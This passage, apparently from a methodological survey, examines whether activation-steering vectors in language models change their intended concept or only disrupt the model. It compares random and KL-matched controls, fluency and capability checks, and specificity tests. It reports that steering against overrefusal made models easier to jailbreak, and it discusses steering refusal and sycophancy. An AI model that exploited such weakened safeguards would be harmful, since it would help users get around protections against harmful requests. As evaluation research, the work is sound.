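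| Size of the cosine with CAA | Effect if positive | Effect if negative | Part that reverses (half the difference) | Part that doesn't (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | −0.70 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| 0.89 | 4.13 | −3.40 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 (CAA itself) | 4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | 0.17 |

The part of the effect that reverses with the sign rises almost in proportion to the cosine, from 15% of CAA's value at 0.12 to 53% at 0.49 and 93% at 0.89. If the pattern holds at 0.30, only about 1.2 of the 3.1 logits there would reverse, and the rest would be a one-sided shift. The curve looks flat because the one-sided shift is large for directions unlike CAA and nearly disappears for directions close to it. This calculation is rough because the groups mix three families of directions, perhaps in different proportions on the positive and negative sides. All the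 data also come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

A vector also needs only slight alignment with the gradient of the behaviour score to beat every random direction. Luo and colleagues built test vectors with known cosines to this gradient and matched them on KL as well. A cosine of 0.05 gave an average effect of 2.50 and a cosine of 0.07 gave 2.92, so a vector about 86 degrees from the gradient would have been enough. The CAA vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.15.

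### Why sign-flipped directions stay close to the original

The four sign-randomised directions that outperformed CAA had cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with the CAA vector, so they were near-copies of the vector they were meant to be a control for.

This happens because random signs rarely balance exactly. When there are more of one sign than the other, the average keeps some of the component that all the pairs share, which is roughly the CAA vector. Rescaling the average then restores much of that component.

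Luo and colleagues turn this argument into a formula. If dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i and u is the unit vector along the average difference, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢᵀu) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. A tells how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the steering vector. For the audited vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Over 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Computing A requires only the stored activations, so any study that uses this control could report it.

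The p-value is valid despite retained alignment if, without the intended effect, either order within each pair would have been equally likely. But retained alignment can cause a targeted vector to fail this comparison.

Even a vector that passed this control might simply promote "No" rather than truthfulness. Flipping a pair in this dataset swaps "No" and "Yes" along with the truthful and sycophantic answers, so random signs would remove a consistent push toward "No" just as they would remove one toward truthful answers.

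The same ambiguity affects an independent result. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the hint that caused the answer. The prompts stated that an expert had picked a particular wrong option, which made models far more likely to choose it. In the model with the strongest result, intervening along a direction fitted to identify the hinted option had a clearly larger effect in all three runs than intervening along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect and changed the activations by a similar amount.

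Eftekharizadeh concludes that the effect wasn't specific enough to show that the explanation uses the hint, and that using only the random direction as a control would have missed this. That conclusion is reasonable, but if the scrambled direction points largely along the original one, much of the 61% to 76% would be due to the original effect. The cosine between the two directions would help show whether they overlap this much.

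### Can any vector pass?

A test that every vector fails isn't informative, so Luo and colleagues later ran positive controls. They built vectors for continuing English text in French, which should be easy to steer, and for detoxifying text, which they expected to be harder. They tested each on 512 items in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, against 999 KL-matched control directions from each of the three families.

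| | Mean effect | Effect near the fifth percentile | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, Qwen | 12.5 | 7.17 | Yes |
| French, DeepSeek | 1.23 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Detoxification, Qwen | 1.12 | −0.29 | No |
| Detoxification, DeepSeek | 2.65 | 0.61 | Yes |

So vectors can pass, including on the items where they work worst. But these runs used a different kind of sign-randomised control. Each block of 16 pairs had exactly eight positive and eight negative signs, so if every pair contained the same amount of the shared part, it would cancel completely, and only differences between pairs would leave a trace of the steering vector. These balanced controls were therefore probably less like the steering vectors, and easier to beat, than those in the sycophancy audit. The French results don't show that the sycophancy vector had a fair chance of passing the original version of the test.

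The three passes are also fragile, since none held in a sensitivity analysis that allowed one sign to be slightly more likely than the other.

New data weakened the sycophancy result further. Luo and colleagues built fresh vectors from 512 fact-checking examples and tested them on 1,024 others. They again compared the vectors with 320 KL-matched directions per family. In Qwen3-14B, adding the vector raised the score by 0.37 and subtracting it lowered the score by 0.90, but about 18% of the sign-randomised directions did at least as well as adding it. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the vector moved the score slightly the wrong way. Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite all failed the full test, and the vectors didn't reliably improve accuracy in any of them. Luo and colleagues' later tests with mirrored prompts and human raters also gave mixed results.

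### The same controls across seven behaviours

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, covers much more ground with fewer controls per vector. The study steered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and corrigibility. Raj chose each layer and strength on separate data, under limits on how much general capability the model could lose. That produced 109 distinct settings. Only then did Raj compare each one with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind:

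- random vectors of the same length as the CAA vector
- label-shuffled vectors, which are sign-randomised directions rescaled to the CAA vector's length
- random vectors matched to the CAA vector on KL.

For the KL match, Raj measured KL at the answer position on 48 prompts from the six behaviours other than the target. The control's KL had to be within 10% of the CAA vector's. This match is closer to the test than Luo and colleagues' because it equalises the disruption of answers to similar questions. It succeeded in 94.7% of attempts overall, but only 82% for Mistral.

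The score is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, out of the two answers offered. A gain is positive when the score moves in the intended direction, so a fall in the score is a positive gain if the aim was to reduce the behaviour. In the table, the figure in brackets is the share of settings in which CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the 20 controls.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
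|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of settings | 23 | 32 | 30 | 24 |
| Average gain with CAA | 0.168 | 0.088 | 0.163 | 0.081 |
| Same-length random | 0.004 (96%) | −0.001 (91%) | 0.002 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) |
| Label-shuffled | 0.002 (96%) | 0.003 (53%) | 0.009 (70%) | −0.011 (79%) |
| KL-matched random | 0.014 (91%) | 0.000 (84%) | 0.001 (80%) | 0.001 (83%) |

Over all 109 settings, CAA gained 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while the three controls averaged between 0.001 and 0.003. The counts in brackets show clearer differences between the controls. CAA met the threshold in 105 settings against same-length random vectors, in 92 against KL-matched ones and in 79 against label-shuffled ones. The KL-matched vectors are harder to beat, as expected if random vectors of equal length disrupt the model too little. Label-shuffled vectors are harder still, which fits what Luo and colleagues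 found, since these vectors also retain part of the steering direction.

Raj treats the counts as descriptive because 20 draws are too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile reliably. Even so, a CAA vector that was no better than its controls would exceed the estimated percentile in at most about 10% of settings. In Llama 3.1 8B, CAA vectors exceeded it in 53% of settings when the controls were label-shuffled vectors, so it remains unclear whether the steering was specific in nearly half the settings.

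### Why one study found a generic shift and the other didn't

KL-matched random directions produced about a quarter of CAA's effect in Luo and colleagues' audit and almost none of it in Raj's. Raj's averaging probably explains much of the difference. Luo and colleagues measured one behaviour and steered in one direction, so a one-sided shift stayed in the average. Raj averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour, so the same shift counted as a gain in one case and a loss in the other.

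Suppose a model shows some behaviour 30% of the time and disruption raises this to 35%, whichever way the vector points. A random vector then gains 0.05 as a control for increasing the behaviour and loses 0.05 as a control for reducing it, so its average gain is zero. If CAA raised the behaviour to 45% and lowered it to 20%, its average gain would be 0.125, close to Raj's figure. Yet a third of the rise to 45% could come from generic disruption, and the control average would not show it.

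This is an inference from the two designs, not a reported result. The cancellation would also be incomplete, because Raj often used different strengths and unequal numbers of settings for the two directions. Raj's scoring may also contribute, because it follows the meaning of the answer whichever letter it has, so a general push towards one letter can cancel across questions. Shifts in different behaviours can also offset each other, and the capability limits may have excluded the most disruptive settings. Reporting the control averages separately for increasing and reducing each behaviour would test the cancellation explanation without new model runs.

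The counts in brackets are less exposed to the problem because Raj computed each one within a single setting. A one-sided shift still affects them, making it harder for CAA to beat its controls if the shift helps the controls and easier if it hurts them.

### Direction matters, but other directions may work too

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that CAA's effects come only from how much it disrupts the model. Random directions that cause the same KL divergence usually have much smaller effects, and reversing the audited vector reversed its effect. But a matched control can't show that a steering vector is the only one that works.

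The formula for Δs shows why two vectors can point in quite different directions and still steer identically at matched KL. If later layers don't use a vector n, adding it changes neither the output nor the behaviour score. Then v and v + n have the same numerator and denominator, and so the same effect at matched KL. But if n is perpendicular to v and three times as long, the cosine between v and v + n is only 0.32.

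*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves this for small steps, provided that such ignored directions exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested it by adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. The trait scores barely changed. The standardised difference averaged 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, both below the paper's 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference.

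The added vectors did affect the models' outputs, though. In a separate test, adding perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector moved the next-token logits 54% to 84% as much as steering did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. The classifiers that scored the traits may have missed these changes. In another comparison, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar scores, possibly because neither moved the scores much. The proof supports non-uniqueness better than the experiments do.

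A steering vector can also have a larger effect than its controls because it encodes something other than the concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* built CAA vectors from questions in which each answer letter always had the same meaning, then reassigned the letters. After the effect of random vectors of equal length was subtracted, the CAA vectors shifted the log-probability gap between the original letters by 3.0 to 4.1, but the gap between the intended meanings by only −1.0 to 2.2, depending on the reassignment. Matching the random vectors on KL wouldn't have revealed this, because random directions don't consistently favour a particular letter.

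## Do fluency and capability checks catch disruption?

Fluency and capability checks measure what steering did to the quality of the text or to the model's other abilities, without needing a control direction. Researchers discard or penalise settings that did too much damage. Four common checks are perplexity, a judge's rating of the text, a limit on KL divergence and a limit on lost benchmark accuracy. They can catch severely degraded output, although perplexity misses some kinds of collapse. But if the text stays fluent, they can't detect a vector that changes answers for the wrong reason.

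### Perplexity and repetition

An upper limit on perplexity filters out word salad but can let loops through. Suppose a steered model writes "hair" 20 times. The unsteered model gives the first "hair" a probability of 0.0001, the next four 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and each one after that 0.95. The average negative log-probability is 0.75, so the perplexity is 2.1. After 100 repetitions it would be 1.2. An ordinary sentence whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, so any limit that allows the sentence also allows the loop. The loop scores low because language models give high probability to continuing a pattern in their context, and the one surprising token at the start affects the average less as the text grows.

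Distinct-2, a repetition measure, catches this easily. It is the number of different adjacent word pairs in a text divided by the total number of pairs. The 20-word loop has 19 pairs, all the same, so it scores about 0.05.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used perplexity and Distinct-2 on summaries written by steered models. Of their quality measures, Distinct-2 responded most to moderate steering. At high strengths, the models first invented facts that suited the steering target, then fell into loops of words associated with it. Neither perplexity nor Distinct-2 measures factual accuracy, so fluent text with invented facts could pass both.

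A steering vector can ruin the text and still have an effect specific to its concept, so damage alone doesn't show that the disruption is generic. Steering a Llama 8B model towards toxicity had little effect until the strength reached about 2, where the quality of the text also collapsed. Some outputs became loops of toxic keywords, and a random direction would be unlikely to produce those particular words.

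### Perplexity on ordinary text

Some studies avoid the loop problem by testing how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote. A model stuck on "hair" predicts such text badly, so its perplexity is high. This measure is closely related to KL. The logarithm of the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity is the average fall in the log-probability of the actual next token, so if steering multiplies perplexity by 1.8, that log-probability falls by 0.59 nats on average. As with KL, an intended change can count as damage. A model steered towards cheerfulness should predict a neutral encyclopedia article slightly worse even if the steering is perfectly targeted.

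Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that this kind of perplexity can change a lot while the steering's effect on behaviour barely changes. They write the steered activation as

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) · v)

where r is the original activation's length, s is the steering direction scaled to length one, and v is a unit vector along the part of the activation at right angles to s. The number γ is the cosine between y and s, which they call the concept score. β sets the new length relative to the old one.

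They tested seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. At a concept score of 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity on Wikipedia passages by a factor of about 1.8. Measures of the intended behaviours stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths they tried. The same direction, with the same concept score and nearly the same effect on behaviour, could therefore fail a perplexity limit at one length and pass it at another.

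Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the concept. But these models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, so β doesn't change the mix of concept and other information that the next layer receives. Alternatively, a longer activation may dilute what later layers add in response to the steering, since they add their output to the unscaled activation. But when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token's activation, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference.

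### What a judge's rating penalises

A judge model can detect loops as well as word salad. The AxBench fluency prompt instructs the judge to give incomprehensible or repetitive text a 0. Wu and colleagues combine the fluency score with the other scores using a harmonic mean, which determines how much a loss of fluency lowers the overall score.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
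| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

Complete loss of fluency reduces the score to zero, but noticeable errors lower it much less. The first row shows a typical unsteered response, which is fluent and relevant but doesn't mention the concept. A vector that adds a trace of the concept and noticeable errors raises the score by 1.2, giving the result in the last row.

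Averaging over responses weakens the penalty further. Suppose every response at a low strength is rated 1, 2 and 2, which gives each a harmonic mean of 1.5. At a higher strength, 80% of the responses are perfect and score 2, while 20% are gibberish and score 0, for an average of 1.6. A researcher who picks the strength with the best average would choose the higher one despite the gibberish.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the three ratings separately. Its test suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for controlling two Gemma 2 models. The table shows how some of these methods changed the 2-billion-parameter model's average ratings on English instructions. Each method ran at the strength that gave it the highest AxBench score.

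| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in instruction rating | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR (learned direction, strength varies by token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| LAT (main direction among activation differences) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| StepODESteer (one step along a learned gradient) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
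| Difference of means with random labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The fluency rating clearly reveals the disruption from LAT and StepODESteer, which lowered fluency more than they raised the concept rating. But it would hardly detect A-PSR's main side effect, which was fluent text that was less relevant to the instruction. The random-label control had almost no effect at the strength selected for it. Yang and colleagues didn't match its level of disruption to that of the other methods, so it can't show how much of those methods' concept gains generic disruption would produce.

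The judge is also imprecise. Yang and colleagues cite the original AxBench validation, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts. The judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, about as closely as the human ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

A good fluency rating on one kind of prompt may not carry over to others. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instructions, the difference-of-means vectors still raised the concept rating by 0.31 on average, but the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

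### Side effects grow with the effect

SteerScope also averages eleven measures of side effects, covering text quality, knowledge, maths, bias, truthfulness and safety. Side effects generally grew as stronger steering increased concept expression. No activation-steering method achieved more concept expression than prompting without a larger average side effect. This result held for more than 99.8% of a million random weightings of the measures, and for about 90% when the weights were concentrated on a few measures.

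That pattern doesn't separate targeted steering from disruption, because a stronger push along either kind of direction should do more damage. The average may also understate the harm to a badly disrupted model, since four of the eleven measures can improve when its outputs degrade. A model that produces gibberish neither fulfils harmful requests nor refuses harmless ones, and a model that guesses at random on the two bias measures favours no group.

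In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) also found that steered answers were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deception, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, apparently including strengths at which coherence approached zero, so they don't describe steering at its best.

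As steering strength increased, coherence fell throughout, while the scores for most behaviours rose to a peak and then fell. The later fall suggests that the judge wasn't simply giving high scores to incoherent text. But one of the largest gains over prompting, more than 60 points, was for hallucination, which generic disruption may also cause. Bas and Novak didn't include a random-direction control, which could have shown how much of the increase came from such disruption.

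### KL as a limit

A limit on KL divergence can reject a steering direction before anyone reads the steered model's output. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) searched for a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests, and used such a limit to discard candidates that changed the model's answers to harmless requests too much.

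A low KL limit makes sense on harmless or unrelated prompts, where most of the KL is unwanted. But on prompts where the behaviour should change, the KL includes the intended effect. Raising a token's probability from 10% to 90% requires a KL of at least 1.76 nats, so a lower limit would rule out that change even if it was the goal. An average KL can also hide rare failures. If steering leaves 99 prompts unchanged and causes a KL of 10 nats on one, the average is only 0.1 nats.

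Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured KL on the prompts whose answers they wanted to change. In the concept-replacement experiments mentioned earlier, they tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the capital of a different US state by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features for the new one. The replacement failed in all 11 observations with a KL of 12 or more and succeeded in 7 of the 19 with a lower KL.

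If KL is measured in nats, a KL of 12 means that the tokens the model had expected became, on geometric average, about 160,000 times less likely. It is unsurprising that nothing useful survived. But even if the 11 failures were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 24%, and Birardi and Paulo chose the threshold after seeing the results.

Some of the swaps below the threshold failed because the features weren't specific enough. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, for example, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. A line fitted to the KL for this swap stays between about 9 and 10 over the strengths tested, so the limit of 12 wouldn't catch the error.

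The limit is more useful for choosing a strength. KL rose roughly in a straight line as Birardi and Paulo increased the amplification from 5 to 20. For a swap from Indiana to Arkansas, the fitted line is

KL ≈ 5.09 + 0.374M

where M is the amplification. The line reaches 12 at M = 18.5. Their rule then reduces M by a fifth and rounds down, which gives 14. At M = 20 the model wrote the meaningless string "tonode", while at M = 5 it correctly named Little Rock. For a swap from Hawaii to Oklahoma, the line starts above 12, so the rule rejects the swap without trying a lower strength.

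Changes in individual logits give more information than KL. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as generic disruption if the logits of the old and new answers both fell and the old answer's logit stayed higher. In the state-capital task, this happened in 39% of swaps with random features, compared with 9% with the best combination of labelled features. Both kinds of swap suppressed the old answer, but the random features usually did nothing to promote the new one.

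### Budgets for lost capability

Before comparing the steering vectors with control directions, Raj limited how much accuracy steering could lose on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest behavioural gain that stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy change had to exclude losses as large as the limit on all three benchmarks.

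Raj then tested the chosen settings on new data without adjusting them. A setting passed if it still clearly changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget.

| Permitted loss | Settings that used steering, out of 56 | Survived on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

With the capability limit set at 1 point, the behavioural effect held up in 23 of the 24 settings, so nearly all the failures came from the capability limit. Those settings didn't necessarily all harm the model. If steering turned some right answers wrong and the same number of wrong answers right, accuracy wouldn't change. But with the 1,500 MMLU questions in the new data, changing roughly 5% of the answers this way would make the confidence interval too wide to meet the 1-point limit. Raj also notes that the low survival rate may partly reflect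 the cautious bounds.

The 3-point budget has the opposite weakness, because more than a third of the answers could change in this balanced way before a setting failed. But disruption usually changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the budget is fairly sensitive to that imbalance. If a model with 65% accuracy began guessing on 5% of four-choice questions, it would lose 2 points, and the lower end of the interval would fall to almost −3.

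The budgets also protect only the abilities they cover. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two other benchmarks. On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, or about 0.06 nats per token, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points.

Only 14 of the 56 falls in maths accuracy were statistically clear. Raj used 64 problems, so if steering switched 20% of the answers between right and wrong, the margin of error on the change in accuracy would be about 11 percentage points. The average over the 56 settings is more precise than any single result, but the results aren't independent because every setting used the same 64 problems.

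Maths scores may fall more because the model has to write out several steps and steering affects each one. If a solution needs eight correct steps and the model gets each right 97% of the time, it solves 78% of the problems. Lowering the success rate per step to 95.5% reduces that to 69%. A small loss that barely shows in a multiple-choice test could therefore have a large effect on longer answers.

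Some steered models also failed to stop writing. Raj generated free-text answers in matched sets of three, with one steered towards a behaviour, one steered away from it and one unsteered. In 12 of 288 sets, at least one answer was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 involved Llama 3.1 8B, steered away from refusal or towards hallucination. Raj removed these sets before rating the behaviours, so the ratings leave out some of the worst damage.

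### Fluent answers that pass every check

Suppose a vector meant to make a model sycophantic only makes it say "yes" more often. A user claims that the Earth is flat and asks whether the model agrees. The steered model replies, "Yes, that's right."

The reply has no odd wording to raise its perplexity. A judge could give it full marks for sycophancy, relevance and fluency, for a perfect AxBench score of 2. The vector would cause little KL divergence on unrelated prompts that don't call for a "yes" or "no". It needn't affect MMLU scores either, because the answers there are letters. The vector passes all four checks because its fault shows only on yes/no questions unrelated to sycophancy, which none of the checks includes.

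Raj's free-text results may include a real case of disruption. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average was 1.35 when steering away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering towards it, as intended. For hallucination, the average was 1.86 without steering and rose to about 2.08 when steering in either direction.

The increase didn't depend on the vector's sign, as we'd expect from generic disruption, even though Raj had chosen these settings under the 3-point capability budget. The evidence is limited because the increase is small, there were only 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings. Steering with KL-matched random directions on the same prompts would help show whether the increase was generic.

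## How can a study show that the effect is confined to the intended concept?

A steering vector can outperform random directions and leave the text fluent while still changing something broader than the intended concept. To rule this out, a study needs cases where the intended effect and a rival explanation would lead to different results. The table lists four ways to create such cases, roughly from weakest to strongest. Each rules out a different rival explanation, so a vector that passes a stronger test still needs to pass the weaker ones.

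| Test | Rival explanation it removes | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the vector's sign | Damage that doesn't depend on the sign, such as flattening | A general push towards "yes" |
| Measure unrelated behaviours | Broad damage to the model | A vector for a neighbouring concept |
| Measure closely related behaviours | A broader change, such as complying with every request | A preference for certain words |
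| Change the task so that the concept and a word preference predict different answers | A push towards a particular word or letter | Anything that predicts the same answers as the concept |

### Reversing the sign

As the earlier worked example showed, flattening can't easily explain a behaviour that strengthens when researchers add a vector and weakens when they subtract it. The anti-sycophancy vector that Luo and colleagues audited had these opposite effects.

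When adding a vector raises a concept's score and subtracting it lowers the score, the rise is better evidence of targeted steering, because any vector that spoils the text would lower the score. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector that made Gemma-2-9B explain things by analogy. Adding it raised the score for analogy quality from 2.74 to 3.53. Subtracting it, on prompts that naturally call for analogies, lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41.

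Researchers should also predict whether adding or subtracting the vector will strengthen the behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a vector pointed towards examples of the concept, yet adding it weakened the concept in the output. A study that required only that adding and subtracting have opposite effects would count these vectors as successes.

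A vector that amplifies whichever answer the model already prefers can look like a truthfulness vector, because adding it can raise the average probability of the right answer and subtracting it can lower that average. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% on four fifths of the questions and 30% on the rest, for an average of 62%. Multiplying every log-odds by 1.5 raises the average to 67%, and dividing by 1.5 lowers it to 58%. But the multiplication also makes the right answer less likely on every question the model was getting wrong.

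*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-4B, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, the model already gave more probability. Reporting results separately for questions the unsteered model gets right and those it gets wrong would reveal this problem.

### Deleting features

Some interventions delete a feature instead of adding a vector, so they have no sign to reverse. The natural control is to delete other features that are just as active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.3-70B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. When they steered the model towards irrelevant topics, it occasionally broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer. To look for the features behind these self-corrections, they compared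 answers paired with their own prompts to answers paired with the wrong prompts.

Zeroing the 26 identified features cut the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing 26 random features, matched on how often and how strongly they were active, gave a rate of 4.2%. The quality of the first attempt was about the same in all three conditions, so general damage probably does not explain the drop.

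McKenzie and colleagues used only three random sets of features as a control, so a rank-based p-value can't fall below 0.25. They also didn't match these sets to the chosen features on how much deleting them changed the output. A check on 20 new prompts adds little, because the fall from 5.0% to 3.8% is a change from about 12 responses to 9. It also isn't clear what concept the chosen features share. Roughly half were more active in on-topic text, and on the new prompts, deleting only those reduced self-correction about as much as deleting only the others. The study therefore shows that the effect is specific to this set of features, but doesn't yet tie it to a concept.

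### Unrelated behaviours

Standard capability tests can miss large side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effect on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour. They compared five methods, including CAA, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

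E = √[average of (steered score − unsteered score)²]

where the average runs over the datasets outside the target area. Squaring stops a gain of 10 points in one behaviour from cancelling a loss of 10 in another. It also means that improvements count as entanglement.

Entanglement on reasoning tests stayed below 2% in every case, so a study that tested only reasoning would have found almost none. On social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and on moral and political judgement, it exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models. For example, suppressing refusal tended to make models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations.

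These figures don't show how much of the change came from disruption, since none of the five methods steers with a random direction. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected settings whose average KL on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. Removing this limit often more than doubled entanglement. The limit may have been excluding disruptive settings, but removing it also allowed stronger steering, which would increase any kind of side effect.

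### Closely related behaviours

The most informative behaviours to check are often those nearest the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three forms:

- general: the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities
- control: behaviours closely related to the target don't change
- robustness: those related behaviours also hold up under unfamiliar or adversarial prompts.

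A review of 12 earlier works on steering found that eight checked the general form, two checked the control form at least in part, and none checked robustness.

Their main example is overrefusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests. A vector that made the model comply with every request would also achieve this, so they also measured whether the steered model still refused harmful requests.

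Goyal and Daumé compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. DiffMean uses the difference between average activations, and LinearProbe uses the weights of a classifier. SSV trains the vector directly on the desired answers, and ReFT-r1 combines a probe with this kind of training. PartialOR finds a direction for false refusals, makes it perpendicular to the direction for justified refusals, and removes it from the activations. The table shows the range of changes they found across the four models, in percentage points.

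| Method | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (maths) | Safety on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | +8 to +32 | −7 to +1 | −1 to +5 | −8 to +4 |
| LinearProbe | +10 to +29 | −5 to 0 | −4 to +7 | −10 to +4 |
| SSV | +4 to +16 | −29 to 0 | −17 to +3 | −3 to +5 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 to +28 | −4 to +3 | −3 to +6 | −7 to +4 |
| PartialOR | +7 to +28 | −2 to +2 | −2 to +4 | −3 to +5 |

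Apart from SSV, the methods did little measurable damage to general abilities, though the check was weak for Gemma-2-2B. Without steering, that model scored 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and zero on GSM8K, so its scores had almost no room to fall. The methods also mostly preserved safety on harmful requests, and PartialOR did well on both general abilities and safety.

Steering against overrefusal reduced robustness. All four models became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, even when the method was explicitly meant to preserve justified refusals. Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on information in the prompt over what they had learned in training. The models still answered correctly when the prompt contained no such information, but irrelevant or misleading information made them answer wrongly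 more often.

Part of the contrast between the control and robustness results may come from how Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength. They maximised compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones, so they had already selected for good results on the control check, but not for resistance to jailbreaks.

They also found that jailbreak prompts produced activations closer to those of harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. If that explains the failure, the failure isn't generic disruption. The vector increases compliance with requests the model represents as harmless, and jailbreaks can make the model represent harmful requests that way.

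### When the user is right

A vector against sycophancy might make a model more truthful or just more contrary. Reversing the vector's sign can't distinguish the two, because a reversed contrarian vector makes the model more agreeable. The mirrored prompts described earlier can distinguish them, because the user is wrong in one version and right in the other. Luo and colleagues found signs of opposition to the user in three of the four combinations of model and measure, where scores rose when the user was wrong but fell when the user was right.

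The exception was Qwen3-14B's score for complete answer choices, which rose by 3.06 when the user was right. Its score on the other measure, which compared true and false continuations, fell by 0.13. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's scores on the two measures fell by 0.29 and 0.13.

Even in the favourable Qwen result, the model didn't give more right answers. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.1% when the user was wrong, a difference of one question, and stayed at 98.4% when the user was right.

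Human ratings of free-text answers conflicted with these scores. To pass, steering had to clearly increase correct answers when the user was wrong, and the data had to rule out a loss of 10 points or more when the user was right. DeepSeek, whose scores had suggested opposition, passed with gains of 17.2 points when the user was wrong and 3.1 when the user was right. Qwen, which had the best score, failed because it gained only 1.6 points when the user was wrong. The answers were short, since nearly all hit a 64-token limit, but the conflict shows that a mirrored test on one measure isn't enough.

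Luo and colleagues had also planned to use an automatic judge to compare these answers with answers produced by hundreds of control directions, but the judge agreed too poorly with the human raters. Its macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every answer category equal weight, was 0.562, below their required minimum of 0.80. DeepSeek's pass therefore counts against simple opposition, but there is no reliable evidence on whether unrelated directions would have improved the answers as much.

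### Changing what the answers mean

Even a vector that passes all these tests might work by making a particular word more likely. Randomising the answer letters when building the vector helps, but doesn't guarantee that the effect is independent of them. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reports that vectors often worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter, and that the favoured letter differed between behaviours.

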